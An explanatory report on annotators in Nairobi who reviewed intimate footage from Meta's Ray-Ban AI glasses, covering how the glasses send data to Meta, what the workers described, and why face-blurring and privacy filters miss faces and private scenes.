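# Human review of intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in Kenya

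## How the glasses work and why people label their footage

On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Nairobi were labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban AI glasses, and that some of it showed nudity, sex, bathroom visits and bank cards. The workers were data annotators, who label, describe or check the images, video, audio and text used to train or test AI systems. They worked for Sama, a contractor to Meta.

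Only some of what the glasses record can reach annotators, depending on what the wearer was using them for at the time. Several accounts of the case have not made this distinction clear.

### The glasses

Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. The frames hold a camera, microphones, open speakers near the ears and a touch panel on the temple. The glasses need a phone, and Ray-Ban also lists a Meta account and a companion app as requirements. The app is called Meta AI, which is also the name of the assistant that answers spoken questions and can use the glasses' camera to do so.

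Fortune (2026) lists the models involved as the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, the Ray-Ban Display and the Oakley Meta HSTN. This list is probably incomplete, because owners of the original Ray-Ban Meta, on sale since October 2023, have been able since early 2024 to ask Meta AI about what they are looking at.

EssilorLuxottica told investors in February 2025 that it had sold 2 million pairs since that launch. Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) put sales for 2025 alone at more than 7 million. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* adds the two figures to get about 9 million, which may count the first weeks of 2025 twice. The figures for 2026 are growth rates. Neerman's *EssilorLuxottica doubles sales of AI glasses* (2026) reports that the category nearly doubled in the first half of the year. Growth then slowed in the third quarter, when revenue from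 wearables rose 20% at constant exchange rates. That figure also includes the company's Nuance Audio hearing devices, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). The total sold must now be well above 10 million.

### What the capture light signals

Every pair has a capture light on the front, a small white LED meant to alert bystanders when the glasses are recording. According to Meta (2026), the light blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video, and it has no off switch. If someone covers the light, the camera stops working. In July 2026 Meta said it was extending that safeguard to lights that people had tampered with or destroyed.

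Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a short policy paper, separates two uses of the glasses' camera. One is capture, meaning live streams and photos and videos that the wearer keeps. The other is AI features, where the camera only feeds the assistant. The light signals capture. Meta allows itself to leave it off for AI features, arguing that people would stop noticing a light that blinked at every AI interaction (a question or command to Meta AI, and any accompanying voice, text, images or video). It promises other protections instead, such as removing key identifying information. The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta is an exception, because its hardware turns the light on for every use of the camera.

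This is hard to reconcile with what Meta told the Swedish newspapers. According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, the company said that the light always comes on when the glasses capture imagery, and the site added that this was true. Going by Meta's own paper, it is true without exception only of the 2023 model. The light may work differently in Live AI, the mode in which the assistant keeps receiving video during a continuing conversation. Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a set of answers for shop staff, says the light stays on throughout a Live AI session. So on a newer pair, a bystander might see the light during a Live AI session but not when the wearer asks a single question about the room.

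### Where a recording goes

By default, ordinary photos and videos do not reach Meta's servers, so reviewers cannot see them. According to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*, the glasses store them until the companion app imports them, saves them to the phone's photo library and clears them from the glasses. Meta says it does not use such pictures to develop its AI, even when the wearer took them by voice command. McArthur, in *Meta's AI-Powered Smart Glasses Raise Concerns About Privacy and User Data*, writes that the photos and videos users take go to Meta's cloud for AI processing. That is too broad, but it is true of pictures the wearer asks the assistant about.

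An optional setting called cloud media sends photos and videos to Meta's servers, where they are automatically deleted after 30 days. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* lists sending a photo by voice as a feature that may require the setting. It is less certain whether a reviewer could see these files. MacRumors (2025) took Meta's April 2025 terms to mean that the company could use them to improve its products. Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* reports a more recent statement from Meta that it does not train AI on the content of users' photos and videos, whatever the cloud setting. The later statement is more direct, but it concerns training and does not quite rule out review for some other purpose.

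Pictures sent with a question to Meta AI do reach Meta's servers. They never appear in the wearer's photo library, Engadget reports, but Meta stores them, and contractors review and label some of them. In a BBC story reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Meta confirmed that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, and said it first filters the material to protect privacy. Human review here means that a person, either an employee or a contractor, looks at or listens to what users sent to an AI system.

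Wearers may send pictures without meaning to. At first the assistant took a picture only after the words "Hey Meta, look and tell me". Since late 2024 it has taken one whenever the wearer's question seems to require it. UploadVR argues that this change made unintended pictures far more likely, because the glasses sometimes detect "Hey Meta" when nobody has said it and may then treat stray talk as a question about the surroundings.

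Wearers do not have to sign up for any of this separately, because using the assistant is enough. Fortune attributes the footage to users who opted into sharing data for AI training, but Meta's documents suggest otherwise. During set-up, wearers choose whether to share what Meta calls Additional Data, which is mostly statistics about how people use the device. Meta states that it does not include photos and videos captured by the glasses. Since April 2025, the assistant's access to the camera has been on unless the wearer switches off "Hey Meta" altogether. In the European Union, Meta began using AI interactions to improve Meta AI only on 27 May 2026, according to Sunglass Hut, three months after the Swedish report.

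Live AI sends much more. After the wearer says "Hey Meta, start live AI", the camera and microphone stay on until the session is paused or stopped, according to Meta's *How to use live AI on AI glasses*. The wearer doesn't have to repeat the wake phrase, so they might forget that a session is running. The assistant may receive something closer to a rapid slideshow than to ordinary video. *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*, a Meta help page for a different feature, compares Live AI to a continuous series of low-resolution images. Meta offers the mode only in the United States and Canada. Live AI material reaches Meta, and both Engadget and UploadVR include it in what contractors can see.

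The video clips the annotators described plausibly came from Live AI, since a single question yields only a still. If so, most of the wearers were in North America, but Meta has not confirmed the source. The reporters repeatedly asked the company where the images came from. According to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*, Meta replied after two months without directly addressing the question.

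Meta has separate rules for voice recordings. When the wearer speaks to the assistant, Meta receives the sound, including background noise, and makes a transcript. Under its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps both by default for up to a year, and trained reviewers examine some of them. Meta changes the pitch of a recording before a reviewer hears it. It also keeps recordings that began by accident and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake, but this limit doesn't cover accidental recordings that the system never detects. Wearers can delete recordings, but in April 2025 Meta removed the option to stop it storing them, although Engadget reports that users in the EU still have that option.

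In May 2025, a Meta spokesperson told Laptop Mag for *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* that saying "Hey Meta, take a picture" would not trigger data collection, but asking about a car in view would. However, the voice notice that took effect that July covers even simple commands, such as skipping a song. The safest reading is that the photo stays private, but a recording of the spoken request may not.

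### What annotators do, and why

Annotators add information to recordings that computers cannot yet reliably extract themselves. The most common form of annotation for pictures is the bounding box, a rectangle drawn tightly around an object and tagged with the object's name. A computer can store the box as the coordinates of two opposite corners. If a rectangle would include too much background, the annotator traces the object's outline instead. For other tasks, annotators write a description of the scene. Help Net Security lists drawing boxes, labeling objects, checking transcriptions and quality control as part of the work.

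Annotators also read transcripts of exchanges with Meta AI and check whether it correctly answered questions about what was in the camera's view, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*. Checks of voice requests can be very simple. In Meta's own example, a reviewer confirms that the glasses played the next song after the wearer asked for it.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness, with nothing to indicate that the photograph shows a fern. A model learns to recognise ferns from examples labelled with the right answer. The model guesses, and the training program measures how far the guess was from the label. The program then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that its next guess for that example would be closer. After a very large number of examples, the model can identify ferns in photographs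 it wasn't trained on.

Much of that learning now comes from captioned pictures on the web, but there are two reasons to use footage from people's homes as well. The first is that pictures from glasses look different. The wearer's head is moving, the light may be poor, and the object may be half out of the frame or one of six on a table. A model that does well on tidy web photos can do badly on these, and the surest way to correct it is with labelled examples of the same kind. The second is that Meta can't measure how often the assistant gets plants right, for example, unless someone knows what the plants were. Neither reason requires pictures of people undressing. Such pictures get in because the collection includes whatever wearers send, on purpose or not, and nobody knows what is in a picture until a person or a program has looked at it.

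Sama is an outsourcing company whose staff in Nairobi did this work for Meta. Meta ended the contract about two months after the Swedish newspapers published, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

### One question about a plant

Suppose a wearer at home wants to identify a plant on the windowsill. What happens next is only partly documented, so some of it has to be inferred.

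1. The wearer asks, "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?" The glasses pick up the wake phrase, and the assistant works out that it needs a picture. This is on record; UploadVR uses the same question as its example.

2. The camera takes a still, which does not go into the wearer's photo library. Engadget confirms this. On a model newer than 2023 the capture light may stay dark.

3. The picture and the spoken question travel to the phone, and from the phone to Meta. Their arrival at Meta is on record. Many of the Swedish shop assistants whom the reporters questioned believed that all data stayed in the app, and the reporters' own tests showed otherwise. The stop at the phone is an inference, though a safe one, since the glasses need the companion app and Meta (2025), in its *Supplemental Meta Platforms Technologies Privacy Policy*, describes that path for cloud media.

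4. A model names the plant, and the wearer hears the answer through the speakers. That Meta uses the picture and the voice recording to provide the answer is in the same policy. That the model runs on Meta's servers and not on the phone is an inference from the picture's being sent there.

5. Meta stores the exchange and may select it for review. Storage is on record, and UploadVR reports that only a portion of responses goes to contractors. How Meta chooses them is guesswork. In its voice notice the company calls reviewers especially helpful with recordings that machines are likely to misinterpret, which suggests that doubtful cases come up more often than chance would have it.

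6. A privacy filter, an automatic process meant to remove identifying details, goes over the picture before any person sees it. Meta has said so publicly and gives the blurring of faces as an example. In a picture of a houseplant it may find nothing to blur.

7. An annotator opens the picture with the transcript and judges the answer. If the assistant said "fern" and the plant is a palm, the annotator marks the answer wrong, and perhaps draws a box around the plant and types in the right name. Each of these tasks is on record as annotation work. That one person would do all of them on one picture is an inference.

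8. The corrected example joins a set that Meta uses to train or test a later version of the assistant. Under its policy Meta may use such material to improve Meta AI and the models behind it. Whether this particular picture ever helps the assistant to recognise the next palm is something that probably nobody, at Meta or elsewhere, could establish.

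## What the annotators told the Swedish newspapers

Some of the material Sama's annotators labelled was ordinary, but several of them told the reporters Naipanoi Lepapa, Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom that they had also seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published the reporters' article on 27 February 2026, and much of the later coverage of the footage is based on it. The article relies on interviews, and the reporters saw none of the footage themselves.

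### The interviews

Lepapa is a freelance journalist based in Kenya. Lindblom is a Swedish investigative reporter who had earlier written a book about Amazon (Nag, *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale*, in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, 2026). Their article opens at the top of a Nairobi hotel, where a nervous man describes what he has seen at work. He could lose everything if his employer found out he was there, according to the passage reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026).

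The reporters interviewed more than 30 Sama employees at different levels of the company. Kanchwala (2026), in *Shocking! Meta Ray-Ban AI Smart Glasses Users Are Being Watched Having Sex*, an article for India's Free Press Journal, reports 32 interviewees, nine of whom annotated video, images and audio for Meta's AI systems. These figures are secondhand, but they are consistent with Ars Technica's *Workers report watching Ray-Ban Meta-shot footage of people using the bathroom* (2026), which relied on a machine translation of the Swedish text. That article describes more than 30 interviewees, "several" of them annotators for Meta, and says some had worked on projects other than the glasses.

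The nine interviewees who worked on Meta's AI systems are the most relevant sources on the footage, because people who label data for other clients can describe the office and the pay but not what the glasses recorded. Some of the nine may not have seen glasses footage either, since Meta's AI systems include more than the glasses. Ars Technica reports that several interviewees had seen glasses footage of people having sex and using the bathroom. Their similar accounts are stronger evidence than a single account would be, although people who work in the same office also hear each other's stories.

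The reporters also spoke to former Meta employees in the United States who had watched annotation done for several Meta projects. According to Kanchwala, they said that sensitive data is not supposed to be used for training AI models but that it can happen anyway. They also said that the automatic blurring of faces sometimes fails. As former Meta employees, they had no job at Sama to lose. Their reported remarks support the annotators' account of how such material could get through, but do not confirm any particular clip.

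All the Sama employees spoke anonymously because they had signed secrecy agreements and feared that dismissal would push them back into poverty. Their anonymity makes the accounts hard to test, since nobody outside the newspapers can ask a witness what was on the screen. However, they took a considerable risk by talking.

Some of the annotators may have had grievances. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026) mentions earlier accusations of labour violations against Sama, particularly over its work for OpenAI. A worker with a grievance might well choose the worst examples to tell a reporter. That would make the scenes seem more common than they were, but it would not mean the worker had made them up.

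### The scenes they described

In the best-known remark, one worker said that some of the videos showed a person "going to the toilet, or getting undressed", in the English text quoted by Daring Fireball. The worker did not think the people knew, because they wouldn't have been recording if they had. This is a reasonable inference from what was on the screen, but the worker could not ask them.

Other workers described people coming out of bathrooms naked or changing their clothes, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Kanchwala writes that some of these people were the wearers' partners, who did not know the glasses were recording them. One worker described the material as "everything – from living rooms to naked bodies".

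An employee also described sex scenes in which one participant was wearing the glasses. TechCabal reported this as wearers "recording themselves having sex", which suggests that they meant to. The employee's words, as Daring Fireball quotes them, establish only that the glasses were on and the camera was working, so some wearers may not have intended to film.

Other clips showed pornography that the wearer was watching. The workers also mentioned bank cards, though accounts differ slightly on how these came to be filmed. According to the newspapers' English text, the cards were visible by mistake, while UploadVR describes people holding up bank cards and sensitive documents. Someone who holds a document up to the camera probably wants the assistant to read it, whereas a card lying on the table may have been filmed by chance.

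Some of the troubling material was text. Annotators who checked the assistant's answers read transcripts about crimes, protests and women's bodies. Kanchwala quotes one worker as telling the reporters that the conversations were not just greetings and could be "very dark things too". Meta AI also runs on phones and computers, so some of these conversations may not have involved the glasses.

One worker described a clip in which the wearer put the glasses on a bedside table. The wearer's wife then came into the room and undressed. In its retelling, TechCabal adds that she was presumably unaware that anyone could see her.

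She was a bystander, meaning here anyone recorded by glasses that someone else is wearing or has left switched on. She had not asked the assistant anything, and by this account nobody was wearing the glasses when she came in. Parts of the story must be the worker's interpretation. An annotator could tell from the picture that the camera had been lowered and set down beside a bed, but presumably guessed that the woman was the wearer's wife, unless something said in the clip made it clear.

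### How the camera could have been on

By default, ordinary photos and videos taken with the glasses never reach Meta's servers, and Meta says it does not train AI on the ones that cloud media sends there. This does not fit well with the obvious explanation, that people filmed themselves on purpose and Meta passed the videos on. A deliberate recording could have reached Sama more easily if the wearer was using Meta AI at the time, because the pictures that contractors review are the ones sent to the assistant.

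That explanation is enough for some scenes. A wearer who asks Meta AI to read a bill may have a bank card in view, and one who asks about something in the bedroom may not notice that a partner has come out of the shower. In both cases, the glasses work correctly and the wearer means to send a picture, but it shows more than they intended.

The moving footage more likely came from Live AI, because a single question to the assistant produces only a still image. The bedside-table clip must be moving footage, since the worker described one event following another, and most of what the workers called videos probably is too. Live AI takes a rapid series of images, which an annotator could easily call a video.

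A wearer who forgot that Live AI was running would have little to remind them except the assistant's replies. To end a session, they must say "Stop live AI" or tap and hold the touchpad. Saying just "Stop" interrupts the assistant but doesn't end the session, according to Meta.

That could confuse wearers, because "Stop" does end some other conversations with the assistant. An optional setting lets the wearer ask a follow-up question without repeating the wake phrase, and Meta says that "Stop" or "Cancel" ends those conversations. A wearer used to this might say "Stop" during a Live AI session, hear the assistant go quiet and assume that the camera was off. Pausing carries a similar risk. One tap on the touchpad pauses the session and turns off the camera and microphone, but another tap turns them back on, and a wearer could easily tap it by accident while taking the glasses off. Nobody has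 shown that either mistake led to the clips.

Android Central's *Ray-Ban Meta tips and tricks* estimates that the Oakley HSTN and the second-generation Ray-Bans might run Live AI for an hour before the battery dies, so a forgotten session would not last all day, but it could last through a shower and a change of clothes. According to Android Central, Meta also recommends the mode for fashion advice, which brings the camera into the room where people get dressed, often in front of a mirror. The camera faces away from the wearer, so a mirror is one of the few ways it could show the wearer's own face and body.

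Live AI is the best explanation for the bedside-table clip, but the wearer had taken the glasses off, and it is unclear whether Live AI keeps running when that happens. Meta's *Session lifecycle*, a technical guide for developers who write apps for the glasses, lists removing or folding them among the events that can change the state of an app's session. Many such events stop the session. If Live AI behaves the same way, the camera should have switched off at about the time the wearer put the glasses on the table. However, the guide covers other companies' apps, and Live AI may work differently. The sensor that detects whether someone is wearing the glasses may also make mistakes. Anyone with a pair in the United States or Canada could probably find out in a few minutes whether Live AI continues after the glasses come off.

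The main alternative explanation is that the clip was an ordinary video. The wearer could have been filming when they put the glasses down, either through carelessness or to film the woman secretly. This would explain the sequence of events, but not how the clip got to Nairobi, unless cloud media was on and Meta used the files in a way it says it does not.

UploadVR offers another explanation for much of the material. It suggests that the glasses falsely detected "Hey Meta" and that the assistant then treated stray talk as a question about the wearer's surroundings, taking pictures nobody had asked for.

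The optional follow-up setting may add to the problem. After a genuine request, the microphone stays on for a while and the glasses process what they hear. Meta says they will not react to speech meant for someone else, but the software could mistake a remark to a partner, such as "What's that on your back?", for a question to the assistant. The assistant might well then take a picture to answer it.

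Mistaken triggers would explain the stills well. They could happen in the bathroom or during sex, and a voice in a pornographic video might set one off without the wearer speaking. They explain video footage less easily, because an accidental Live AI session would require the glasses to mishear a longer, more specific phrase. The theory is UploadVR's own. It does not appear in the newspapers' English text, and none of the workers' published remarks mention finding a misheard "Hey Meta" in the transcript.

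If pictures taken by mistake do reach reviewers, they may make up a larger share of what annotators see than of what the glasses capture. This would happen if Meta favours doubtful cases when it selects material, because an exchange in which the assistant answered a question nobody had asked would be a strong candidate for review.

Some of the footage may also not have come from customers. Technology companies sometimes pay people to wear cameras at home and record everyday tasks for AI training. The worker who thought the people in the videos didn't know they were recording was evidently not describing paid participants, and no published evidence suggests that any were involved. But Meta has not said where the footage came from, and an annotator might not be able to tell.

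### What the reporters could not see

The reporters had no access to the material that Sama's workers handle or to the area where they annotate it, according to Ars Technica. Sama has cameras in the office and bans phones, so workers would have found it very hard to take a copy out. UploadVR reproduces an image from Svenska Dagbladet and captions it a "depiction of the problem".

This matters most when explaining why the camera was on. A file from the annotation system might show which feature produced it, when, and perhaps in which country. Without one, the explanations above rest on how the glasses work and on a few sentences from people recalling what they saw.

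Nobody outside Meta and Sama knows how common such clips were. TechCabal writes that workers encountered sensitive material "regularly", and Help Net Security refers to repeated exposure. The newspapers' English article gives no frequency. "Regularly" could be true even if such clips were very rare, because annotators review so much material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an annotator checks 500 items a day and that one item in 10,000 is intimate. In 20 working days, each annotator would see about one such item and a team of 100 would see about 100, which would give the team plenty to tell a reporter.

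It is also unclear which countries the footage came from. Video from Live AI would mostly have come from North America, but stills could have come from anywhere the assistant answers questions about pictures, including parts of Europe. The reporters asked Meta whether workers abroad could see private recordings made in countries such as Sweden, and Help Net Security reports that they got no direct answer. Their test of the app showed that data left the phone, but not that any of it reached Nairobi.

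The annotators in Nairobi were labelling stored material, though some retellings could give the impression that they were looking through the glasses live. Kanchwala's headline describes users "being watched" having sex, and Ars Technica mentions "live data annotation". The latter phrase comes from a machine translation and most likely means that the former Meta employees had watched annotators at work.

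### What Meta has confirmed

Meta confirmed to the BBC that contractors review some of what people share with Meta AI. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta also confirmed, when commenting on ending the contract, that Sama had worked for it. The annotators were therefore telling the truth about who they worked for and the kind of work Meta has contractors do. Meta has not publicly confirmed the bedside-table clip or any of the other scenes.

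Before publishing, the reporters asked Meta where the images came from, what was supposed to stop sensitive material from reaching annotators, how Meta audited its subcontractors and how long it stored voice and video recordings. According to Help Net Security, a spokesperson in London eventually sent a written statement that described how data gets from the glasses to the phone and referred the reporters to Meta's terms of use and privacy policy. The reporters had asked mainly about what happens to the data after it reaches the phone.

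After the story had spread, Meta said more specifically that subcontractors review only content that users choose to share, and that it filters the content first (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2026, *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses*). If "choose to share" means that the person knew a picture was being sent, Meta's statement contradicts the workers' accounts. If it means only that someone was using Meta AI, then a wearer who had forgotten about a Live AI session would count as having chosen. A picture set off by a misheard word is hard to call chosen in either sense. The woman in the bedside-table clip did not choose to share anything, whatever the wearer had agreed to.

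Earlier cases make the annotators' accounts easier to believe. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that contractors reviewing recordings from Amazon's Echo speakers had heard intimate bedside conversations, and The Guardian found the same happening with Apple's Siri, as UploadVR recalls. In response, Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in. Those devices listened for a wake phrase in people's homes, and the companies sent some recordings to human reviewers. Meta's glasses work the same way but also have a camera, so it would be surprising if reviewers never saw anything private.

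Later coverage has kept the accounts in the news without always adding evidence. Nag's July article was about Lindblom's work. In September a new privacy lawsuit accused Meta of using the glasses to train its AI, as Hong reported in *Feeding the beast* (2026). Neither independently confirms what was in the clips. That confirmation would have to come from another annotator with first-hand knowledge, Meta's or Sama's records, or a wearer who recognised the scene.

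## Why faces and private scenes got past Meta's filters

Meta's privacy filter is meant to blur faces before anyone reviews a picture, but annotators told the Swedish newspapers that they could sometimes see faces. One of the former Meta employees said the software missed some, especially in difficult light.

That explains why faces were visible, but not why annotators saw other private content. Even a perfect face filter would leave a naked body or a bank card visible to them, because it detects only faces. Blurring the faces would have done little to improve most of the scenes that troubled the annotators.

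Published tests show how well tools similar to Meta's filter work on video from head-mounted cameras. They can't show how often Meta's own filter fails, because Meta has not named the software it uses on footage from the Ray-Ban glasses.

### How face blurring works

The usual method is to detect faces, track them from frame to frame and then mask them.

Face detection uses a neural network trained on pictures with boxes drawn around the faces. In each frame, the network marks everything that might be a face with a rectangle and a score for how likely it is to be one. Whoever runs the software chooses a threshold, and the program ignores any rectangle that scores lower. Lowering the threshold means the software catches more faces but also blurs more things that aren't faces, such as a clock or a cushion pattern.

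In video, the program can then link the rectangles across frames. If it finds a face in frames 10 and 12 but not in frame 11, it can fill the gap, since a head doesn't move far in a thirtieth of a second. Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCap-10k*, extended each series of linked rectangles forwards and backwards in this way before releasing 10,000 hours of video from cameras on workers' hats. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a collection of tools for hiding faces, can instead skip detection on some frames and reuse the previous rectangles, which is much faster but slightly less accurate. On a head-mounted camera, the whole picture shifts whenever the wearer looks round, so a reused rectangle may no longer cover the face.

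The program usually masks a face by enlarging the rectangle a little and blurring everything inside it. Hughes and colleagues enlarged theirs by 15%, which was small enough to keep the blur off nearby hands. They used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. They saved the blurred video as a new file and did not distribute the originals, so nobody who downloads the collection can undo the blur.

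Tracking can't correct a missed face in the single still that goes with a question to Meta AI, because there are no neighbouring frames. Live AI uses multiple frames, but their low resolution makes distant faces harder to find.

### How many faces the software finds

Researchers measure these tools mainly by recall, the share of faces in the footage that the software finds. If it finds 94 of 100 faces, recall is 94% and six faces stay visible.

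Meta has published face-detection rates for EgoBlur, a tool it built for its Project Aria research glasses. Nothing published links EgoBlur to the Ray-Ban glasses. In *EgoBlur*, Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues (2023) first tested the tool on Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos of people talking to a camera. It found 99.8% of the faces, and the result hardly varied with age, gender or skin tone.

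They then tested EgoBlur on footage from Aria glasses, in which annotators had marked 23,242 faces in 18,508 frames. Recall fell to 93.8% in colour and 89.9% in greyscale. The annotators had also noted which faces were in the dark, partly hidden and so on. The table gives recall on the colour footage for EgoBlur and RetinaFace, a widely used detector from academic research.

| Faces in colour footage from Aria glasses | RetinaFace | EgoBlur |
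|---|---|---|
| All faces | 90.5% | 93.8% |
| Not facing the camera | 87.7% | 92.8% |
| Partly hidden | 85.1% | 89.2% |
| In light that is too dark | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Cut off by the edge of the picture | 37.0% | 43.0% |

Face filters do work less well in the dark, as the former employee said. In colour, EgoBlur missed about 6% of all faces but 15% of those in the dark, and in greyscale it missed 24% of the dark ones. It did much worse on cut-off faces, missing more than half. A person standing very close to the wearer, such as a partner in the same bathroom, will often be only partly in the picture, so face filters may do worst on intimate footage.

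RetinaFace's detection rate varies widely with the footage. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), a collection of first-person video with eye-movement data, used RetinaFace to blur bystanders. It found over 99% of faces in a sample of typical frames and over 87% in the most challenging sessions, compared with the 25.1% that Hughes and colleagues measured on the hat footage.

They attribute the difference to the detectors' training data, which is mostly photographs taken at eye level. The hat cameras often filmed faces from above, through fisheye lenses that distort the edges of the picture. Some faces were small and far away. Tools and hands covered some, and the wearer's head movements blurred others. Sometimes the wearer's own face appeared in a mirror.

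Hughes and colleagues therefore trained their own detector on about 1,000 hours of this footage, in which people had marked the faces. It found 77.3% of 1,336 faces in recordings not used in training, but only 51.1% of the smallest ones. These figures are for the detector alone, before tracking fills any gaps. The camera on the Ray-Ban glasses sits at eye height, so the Aria results are probably a better guide to ordinary use, though they may be a poor one for glasses lying on a bedside table.

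Other researchers have also found gaps in EgoBlur's detection. For *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person recordings of emergency medical work, researchers ran a second detector and a tracking program after EgoBlur because EgoBlur may miss faces that are partly hidden or seen from the side. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) reports that EgoBlur's default threshold of 0.9 "misses many objects" in a test on driving footage, so the test also included a run at 0.5.

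Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. When Hughes and colleagues allowed one false alarm in every five frames, their detector found 87.7% of faces. They chose to allow only one in every twenty, the setting that gave 77.3%, because a false alarm often blurs the worker's hands or the object in them, and footage for training robots is of little use without those. The same problem arose with tiny faces in the driving test, where removing a minimum size of eight pixels caught a few more faces but multiplied the false alarms by about five.

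Anyone filtering footage for Meta AI faces a similar choice. An annotator can't judge whether the assistant named a plant correctly if a blur covers the plant. Meta therefore has a reason to prefer a stricter threshold for blurring, though it has not said what setting it uses.

Computing time is less likely to be the obstacle. According to the project page for Meta's *EgoBlur*, the current version takes about 21 milliseconds to search a two-megapixel colour picture on a graphics processor. At that speed, one processor could search a million pictures in under six hours. A company of Meta's size could afford to run a second detector to catch what the first one missed.

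### Two illustrative calculations

Even very high recall leaves many faces visible when there is enough footage. The two calculations below use invented inputs and are not estimates of what happened in Nairobi.

EgoBlur found 93.8% of faces in footage from glasses. At that rate, 62,000 of every million faces would stay visible. A filter that found 99% would still leave 10,000 visible.

Ten seconds of ordinary video has about 300 frames. If one face is in view throughout, and the filter has a 99% chance of finding it in each frame, independently of the other frames, the chance that it finds the face in all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance that it misses the face at least once is therefore about 95%.

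Real misses tend to cluster, because a detector that fails when the room is dark or the person has turned away will probably fail in the next frame for the same reason. If they clustered completely, one clip in 100 would show the face from beginning to end and the other 99 would never show it. Real footage lies somewhere between that and independent misses, so fewer than 95% of clips would have a miss, but many of the misses would last longer.

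Tracking is good at repairing a miss of one or two frames. It does much less for a face that the detector never finds, because there is no detection to extend. After tracking, most clips would probably have properly blurred faces, and a few would show a face clearly for some time. This would fit with annotators seeing faces only sometimes.

### What a face filter leaves visible

Blurring faces makes people harder to identify. That has some value even when the reviewer is a stranger on another continent, because files can leak and some people in them are famous. But it doesn't reliably hide identity. *MIRAGE* (2026), a proposal for protecting people filmed by smart glasses, points out that software can recognise people by their clothing, body shape, posture and gait. It argues for covering the whole person.

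Covering the whole body would also have hidden much of what the annotators described. One approach is to replace each person with an artificial figure, but that can be slow. *MIRAGE* cites a system that takes minutes to process a five-second clip on a data-centre graphics processor. A plain grey shape would presumably need much less processing, but it would hide what the person was doing. The wearer's own hands and body would remain exposed unless they were covered too.

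Most published tools are narrower. EgoBlur looks for faces and vehicle licence plates, which suits research glasses worn in the street but does little to protect people filmed in a bathroom. Izadi (2026), *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, also lists face redaction among the protections for Google's glasses.

Hiding bank cards, letters and screens requires software that can tell what they reveal. Wang and Zhang (2026) studied this in *EgoVeil*. Ten people wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and recorded about six hours of video in one-minute clips. They then went through frames from their own recordings and marked everything they would want hidden.

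Most participants agreed that the security code on a credit card was private, but they disagreed about much else. Some marked the shipping label on a parcel because it showed a name and address, while others were happy to share an unopened package. Several didn't mind a computer screen being visible until it showed an email or a private conversation. One person marked the hands only while cracking their knuckles, which they considered a bad habit. Filtering by a fixed list of objects would have missed many of these details and hidden a lot that nobody minded.

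Wang and Zhang then asked a general AI model to choose which numbered parts of each picture to hide. It found only 7.93% of what the wearers had marked. The model was fairly small, so a larger one might do better. Their own system first describes each part of the picture in words, then judges the description using the wearer's earlier choices. It found 84.42%, but only 58.01% of what it hid was something the wearer wanted hidden.

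The system needs the wearer's help to do this well. In a separate test on the last fifth of each person's clips, it found 25.10% of the private parts with no record of that person's choices and 92.22% with a full record. Meta could ask wearers to correct its filter in the same way, but it would first have to show them the pictures. The method also learns only what the wearer wants hidden, and a partner who walks into the room might want different things hidden.

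Nudity ought to be easier to detect, because that doesn't require reading a label or knowing someone's preferences. Meta already has software that can recognise and blur nude pictures in Instagram direct messages. It hasn't said whether it ran similar software on footage from the glasses. If it did, the software must have missed some of the scenes.

The former employees said that sensitive data is not supposed to be used for training, but someone or something has to recognise the material as sensitive before it can be kept out. If annotators do this, they can stop a picture from reaching the model only after they have seen it.

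Ordinary rooms are even harder to filter, because the inside of a home can reveal the owner's religion, health or income, and blurring all of it would leave the annotator nothing to check. Sound has a similar problem. Meta changes the pitch of recordings, but that doesn't remove a name or address that somebody says aloud.

### Discarding whole clips

Meta could discard any clip that seemed to contain nudity, sex or a toilet before an annotator opened it, rather than masking parts of the clip. It would then not need to find the exact outline of a body in every frame. One suspicious frame would be enough to reject the whole clip, so a single false alarm would also discard it.

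The loss might be proportionally small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 clips in a million are intimate, and that a screening program catches 95 of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the harmless ones. Annotators would then see five intimate clips instead of 100. Meta would lose about 20,000 harmless clips, far more than the 95 intimate ones caught, but would keep about 98% of the usable material.

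A cautious program would tend to reject footage of bathrooms, bedrooms, swimming pools and bare skin, so the losses would not be random. The assistant could then get worse at reading a shampoo bottle or a medicine label, or at answering questions from someone with poor eyesight who is getting dressed. Meta might also have trouble measuring the decline, because it would have thrown away examples it needed to do so.

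These drawbacks seem modest compared with showing strangers someone on the toilet, and Meta could reduce them by collecting the missing examples from people who agree to it. Hughes and colleagues did something like this for their whole collection. The people wearing the hats signed consent forms, received extra pay and recorded only at work, and the cameras captured no sound. The footage largely lacks household and personal activities. That is a weakness for building a home assistant, but paid volunteers could also record everyday tasks in their own kitchens and bathrooms.

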